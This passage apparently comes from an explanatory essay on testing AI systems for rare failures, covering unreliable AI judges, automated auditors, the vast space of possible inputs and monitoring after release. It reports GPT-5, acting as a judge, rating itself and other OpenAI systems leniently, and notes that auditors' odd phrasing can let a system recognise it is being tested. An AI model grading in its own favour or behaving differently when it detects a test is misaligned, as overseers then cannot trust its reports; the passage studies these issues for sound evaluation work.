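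Anthropic found some bias of this kind. As a judge, GPT-5 rated itself and two other OpenAI systems more leniently than the other judges did. Another judge, o4-mini, mostly gave scores of 1 or 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. When the same judge graded the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically only 0.75 to 0.85.

To address the unreliability of AI judges, Anthropic averages the scores of several judges, makes each one quote its evidence before grading, and has people read a sample of the transcripts. Reading 109 transcripts is also far less work than reading 10,000, so an AI judge is useful for deciding what a person should look at, even if its scores are too unreliable to decide whether to release a system.

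### Failures that no user would cause

Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can find failures too rare ever to occur in use. Automated auditors may also find such failures, because they don't write like people. Anthropic's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as human users and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. These habits can also help the system recognise that it is being tested.

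In driving, engineers can penalise improbable scenarios because they have recordings of real traffic. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a record of past queries or a small trial release, which Jones and colleagues recommend. Neither covers uses that people haven't thought of yet. A tester worried about attackers also shouldn't discard a strange query just because ordinary users would never send it.

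### No edge and no proof of a maximum

The size of a leak ranges from zero to a full break of the largest pipe, but the text an AI system might read has no such limits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but an agent may read documents thousands of words long, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the meaningful texts. There is also no agreed way to measure how much an unusual text differs from an ordinary one.

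A tester can make the search manageable by varying the features of a scenario instead of its wording, as with the 81 combinations of task, tools, permissions and pressures. If she runs each combination many times, she will learn which is worst, but not whether a fifth feature would have mattered more.

Lee and colleagues say that searches of this type generally can't prove the absence of failures. Mathematical verification can, but it has difficulty with large and complex systems. The guarantee from 59 runs in the reactor study applies only to scenarios drawn at random, so it doesn't cover these searches, which are deliberately not random. A tester could use a search to find severe failures and a separate random sample to estimate how common failures are.

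Jones and colleagues also propose continuing the forecasts after release. The developer would track the riskiest queries that users send and estimate how much longer the system can run before a failure becomes likely. This replaces guesses about future users with evidence, and the developer can update the trend as the number of queries grows. However, this monitoring gives no warning of a failure that appears suddenly, and even one occurrence may be unacceptable if the failure is harmful enough.
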